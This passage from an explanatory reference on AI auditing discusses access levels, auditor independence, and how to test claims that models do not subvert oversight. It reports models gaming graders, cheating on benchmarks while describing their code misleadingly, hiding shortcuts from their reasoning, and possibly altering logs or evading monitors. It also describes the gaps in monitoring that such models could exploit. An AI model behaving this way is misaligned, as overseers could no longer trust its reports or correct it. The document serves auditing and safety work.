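The levels are an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's Code of Practice requires but does not specify. The Code does suggest giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is worth less to evaluators who have no time to read it. Information also cannot replace access to the model. A backdoor may be very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset.

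Both schemes follow the same general order, starting with queries and the raw chain of thought and reserving full white-box access and the most detailed training information for the higher levels. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-authored both papers.

The schemes disagree on details that would matter in a contract. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next word, in AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues count logits as grey-box access, which starts at AL2, and also treat fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Casper's earlier paper on black-box audits treated fine-tuning as white-box. A developer and an auditor could therefore both agree to "grey-box access" and expect different things, so they would do better to list the permitted methods.

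The access levels also have a serious gap for alignment. Charnock and colleagues wrote them for tests of dangerous capabilities, so their list of training information covers what the datasets contain and how the developer filtered them, but not the rules for scoring the model's answers. A developer could supply everything on that list without revealing that training had rewarded deception.

### The cost and supply of auditors

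Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain, and the lowest, for AAL-1, looks optimistic. The three Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access on one narrow inquiry, and that amount would take up at least two thirds of an AAL-1 budget. Automation could make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues note that auditors may also need more computing power as the stakes rise.

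Even at $5 million a year, one of the higher estimates, an AAL-3 audit would add at most 1.5% to the AI spending of any company large enough to fall under the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement.

Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills.

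A shortage of clients also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them all the same would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%. Few auditors could find that many. Small firms may also turn down the riskiest models, which most need an audit, for fear of a lawsuit they could not afford.

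Better funding and more staff would not resolve Cotra's objection, described earlier, that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. A high assurance level shows how much the auditor could examine, but it does not make a weak test of alignment stronger.

### Four claims about subversion

An assurance level describes a whole audit, but an auditor checking one claim may need a great deal of one kind of material and none of another. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out claims that are specific enough to match with evidence. Apollo focuses on subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. To continue developing frontier AI safely, it argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

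- **Training:** training did not reward subversion.
- **Testing:** strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
- **Internal use:** the model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
- **Detection:** the developer would notice subversive reasoning.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers the same four areas. The claims about testing and internal use depend partly on the claim about detection, because testers and monitors often read a model's reasoning to learn what it is trying to do. If the model has learned to leave its plans out of that reasoning, clean test results and logs are much weaker evidence. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the detection claim early.

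### Did training reward subversion?

The records most likely to refute this claim are the scoring rules, the training tasks, and transcripts of high-scoring attempts. If a programming task gave full marks to a model that had disabled the script checking its work, then training rewarded subversion, even if nobody at the company intended it. An auditor could not discover this from the weights, because they are the product of all the training and contain no record of what earned a score.

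An auditor could not read every training transcript, but could search for high-scoring attempts in which the model changed monitoring scripts, permissions or grading code, and read those in full. The developer's own searches are a useful starting point, especially where they failed. At Anthropic, for example, an auditor could begin with the 4% of training tasks on which the company's scan for power-seeking failed.

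Checkpoints can show whether a tendency grew during training. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for. An auditor with only the final model might notice this preference but would have less evidence that training caused it. To make the comparison, the auditor needs to query several checkpoints but does not need copies of them.

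### Do strong tests bring out subversion?

An auditor could refute this claim, as Apollo words it, by getting the model to attempt subversion or by showing that the developer's tests were weak. To judge the tests, the auditor needs a full list of the evaluations and red-teaming exercises, including any that the developer abandoned or left out of its report. The auditor needs access to the model to run better tests, and preferably permission to fine-tune it, because fine-tuning did the most to expose hidden abilities in the sandbagging game.

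The auditor also needs complete transcripts, including any code the model wrote. peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 through an unfinished benchmark that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first, even the runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating looked innocent, because the model described its solutions plausibly. But the code used slightly different numbers from the descriptions, which materially changed what the solutions did. An auditor who read only the descriptions would probably have concluded that the grader was wrong.

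Test results can also look better than the model's behaviour in training. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. An auditor who saw only the sabotage tests would have missed this behaviour, though gaming a grader is not necessarily subversion in Apollo's sense.

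An auditor could check the strength of the tests by running them on a model trained to sabotage its monitors. If the tests miss the sabotage, a clean result for the real model is weak evidence that it is safe. If they catch it, they can detect at least one kind of subversion, though perhaps not a subtler kind that developed on its own.

### Did the model attempt subversion in internal use?

One transcript of a model disabling its monitor would refute this claim, but no sample of innocent transcripts can confirm it. Suppose a developer's agents ran 10 million sessions and attempted subversion in five of them. An auditor who read a random 100,000 sessions, or 1%, would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one attempt:

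1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

The auditor needs to run an automated search of all the logs and then closely read whatever it flags. Anthropic's incident review suggests that this is practical, as long as the search covers every relevant set of transcripts.

Neither the weights nor the training data can replace logs of internal use. Red-teaming records help the auditor interpret these logs. For example, if the developer's red team found that the monitor missed actions split across several agents, the absence of alarms is no evidence that agents did not cooperate in this way.

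Some logs may be missing, because a company's monitors may not cover every deployment. The auditor would need a list of all internal deployments and a separate record to check it against, such as bills for computing time. A model that subverted its developer might also have altered its own transcript, so the auditor should look for gaps in the logs as well as suspicious behaviour.

### Would the developer notice subversive reasoning?

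The small Google training run described earlier shows how this claim can fail. According to Dragan and Popa, the penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

A rough calculation from the figures that Cheng quotes shows how misleading this could be. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model mentioned about 89 and was silent about 11. If shortcuts became 26% more common, like the features of solutions that go with them, there would be 126 at the end, 36.4% of them silent:

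126 × 0.364 ≈ 46 silent shortcuts

126 − 46 = 80 mentioned shortcuts

The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. But an auditor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's output would have seen a fall from 89 to 80, and one who counted hacking-related words would have seen a 61% drop. Both might have concluded that Google had made progress.

How far an auditor could get depends on the material available:

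| What the auditor could see | What they would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| The final model's answers | Many shortcuts are correct solutions, because they pass the automated tests |
| Its written reasoning as well | The model has few dishonest intentions, because it rarely mentions shortcuts |
| Answers and reasoning from several checkpoints | Shortcuts became more common while the model wrote about them less, for an unknown reason |
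| The training records | The scoring process penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning |

A careful auditor with several checkpoints would have grounds for suspicion but could not identify the cause. The model might have mentioned shortcuts less often only because practice had made them routine. The training records largely rule this out, because they show that the model kept mentioning shortcuts in the comparable run without pressure on its reasoning.

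An auditor who read the scoring settings would almost certainly find the cause. Anthropic's corrected answer to METR showed that a written statement from the developer is not enough, so the auditor should check the settings of every run that contributed to the model. This requires reading code but not access to the weights.

Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An auditor could verify that policy in the same settings. The accident involved shortcuts in a small run, so it does not show that a commercial model has learned to hide subversion.

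Even without such a penalty, a model may be able to keep its plans out of its reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not yet exist. A model with this ability does not necessarily use it to hide anything, but its clean reasoning is less reassuring. An auditor can test for the ability with queries and the raw chain of thought. Developers should keep older models available so that auditors can apply new tests to them.

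Red-teaming can test detection more directly. A red team could instruct a model to complete a forbidden side task without revealing it, then count how often the developer's monitor detects it. If the monitor often failed, the records would refute the claim. If it usually succeeded, the auditor would still want to know whether the red team had tried hard enough, and whether the model had written down its plan only because it was following instructions.

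### Matching the material to the access

The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and no auditor or developer has adopted it as a standard. It covers the four kinds of material described at the start, plus logs of internal use, which Apollo's claim about such use depends on. It assumes the developer may be careless or selective but does not forge its records. An auditor who suspected forgery would need something closer to AAL-4.

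| Material | Claims it can refute | Least access that suffices | Protection | What the auditor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Testing; detection | Permission to query, fine-tune and analyse the model where it is, without receiving a copy | The developer's servers or an enclave; limits on outgoing data; an isolated test environment | The version tested, the methods and the scores |
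| Training data and records | Training; detection | The scoring code and settings for every relevant run; a search of high-scoring transcripts; queries to selected checkpoints | A reading room or monitored laptop; confidentiality agreements; rules on working for competitors | Whether training rewarded subversion or penalised reasoning, and how many runs the auditor checked, but not the training method |
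| Evaluations | Testing | A list of all tests, including abandoned ones; complete transcripts that the auditor selects; permission to repeat some tests | Secrecy for both sides' test questions | Test conditions, sample sizes and all relevant results, including bad ones, but not questions that testers will use again |
| Red-teaming records | Testing; internal use; detection | A list of all exercises with the effort, result and repair for each; full records of those the auditor selects | A few named readers on the developer's premises; a fixed delay for repairs before publication | The hours spent, the number and severity of failures, and how many remain open, but not working attacks |
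| Logs of internal use | Internal use | An automated search of all logs; full transcripts of flagged sessions; a separate record to check for missing logs | Analysis on the developer's servers; removal of personal data | The share of internal use that the logs cover, and the number and type of incidents |
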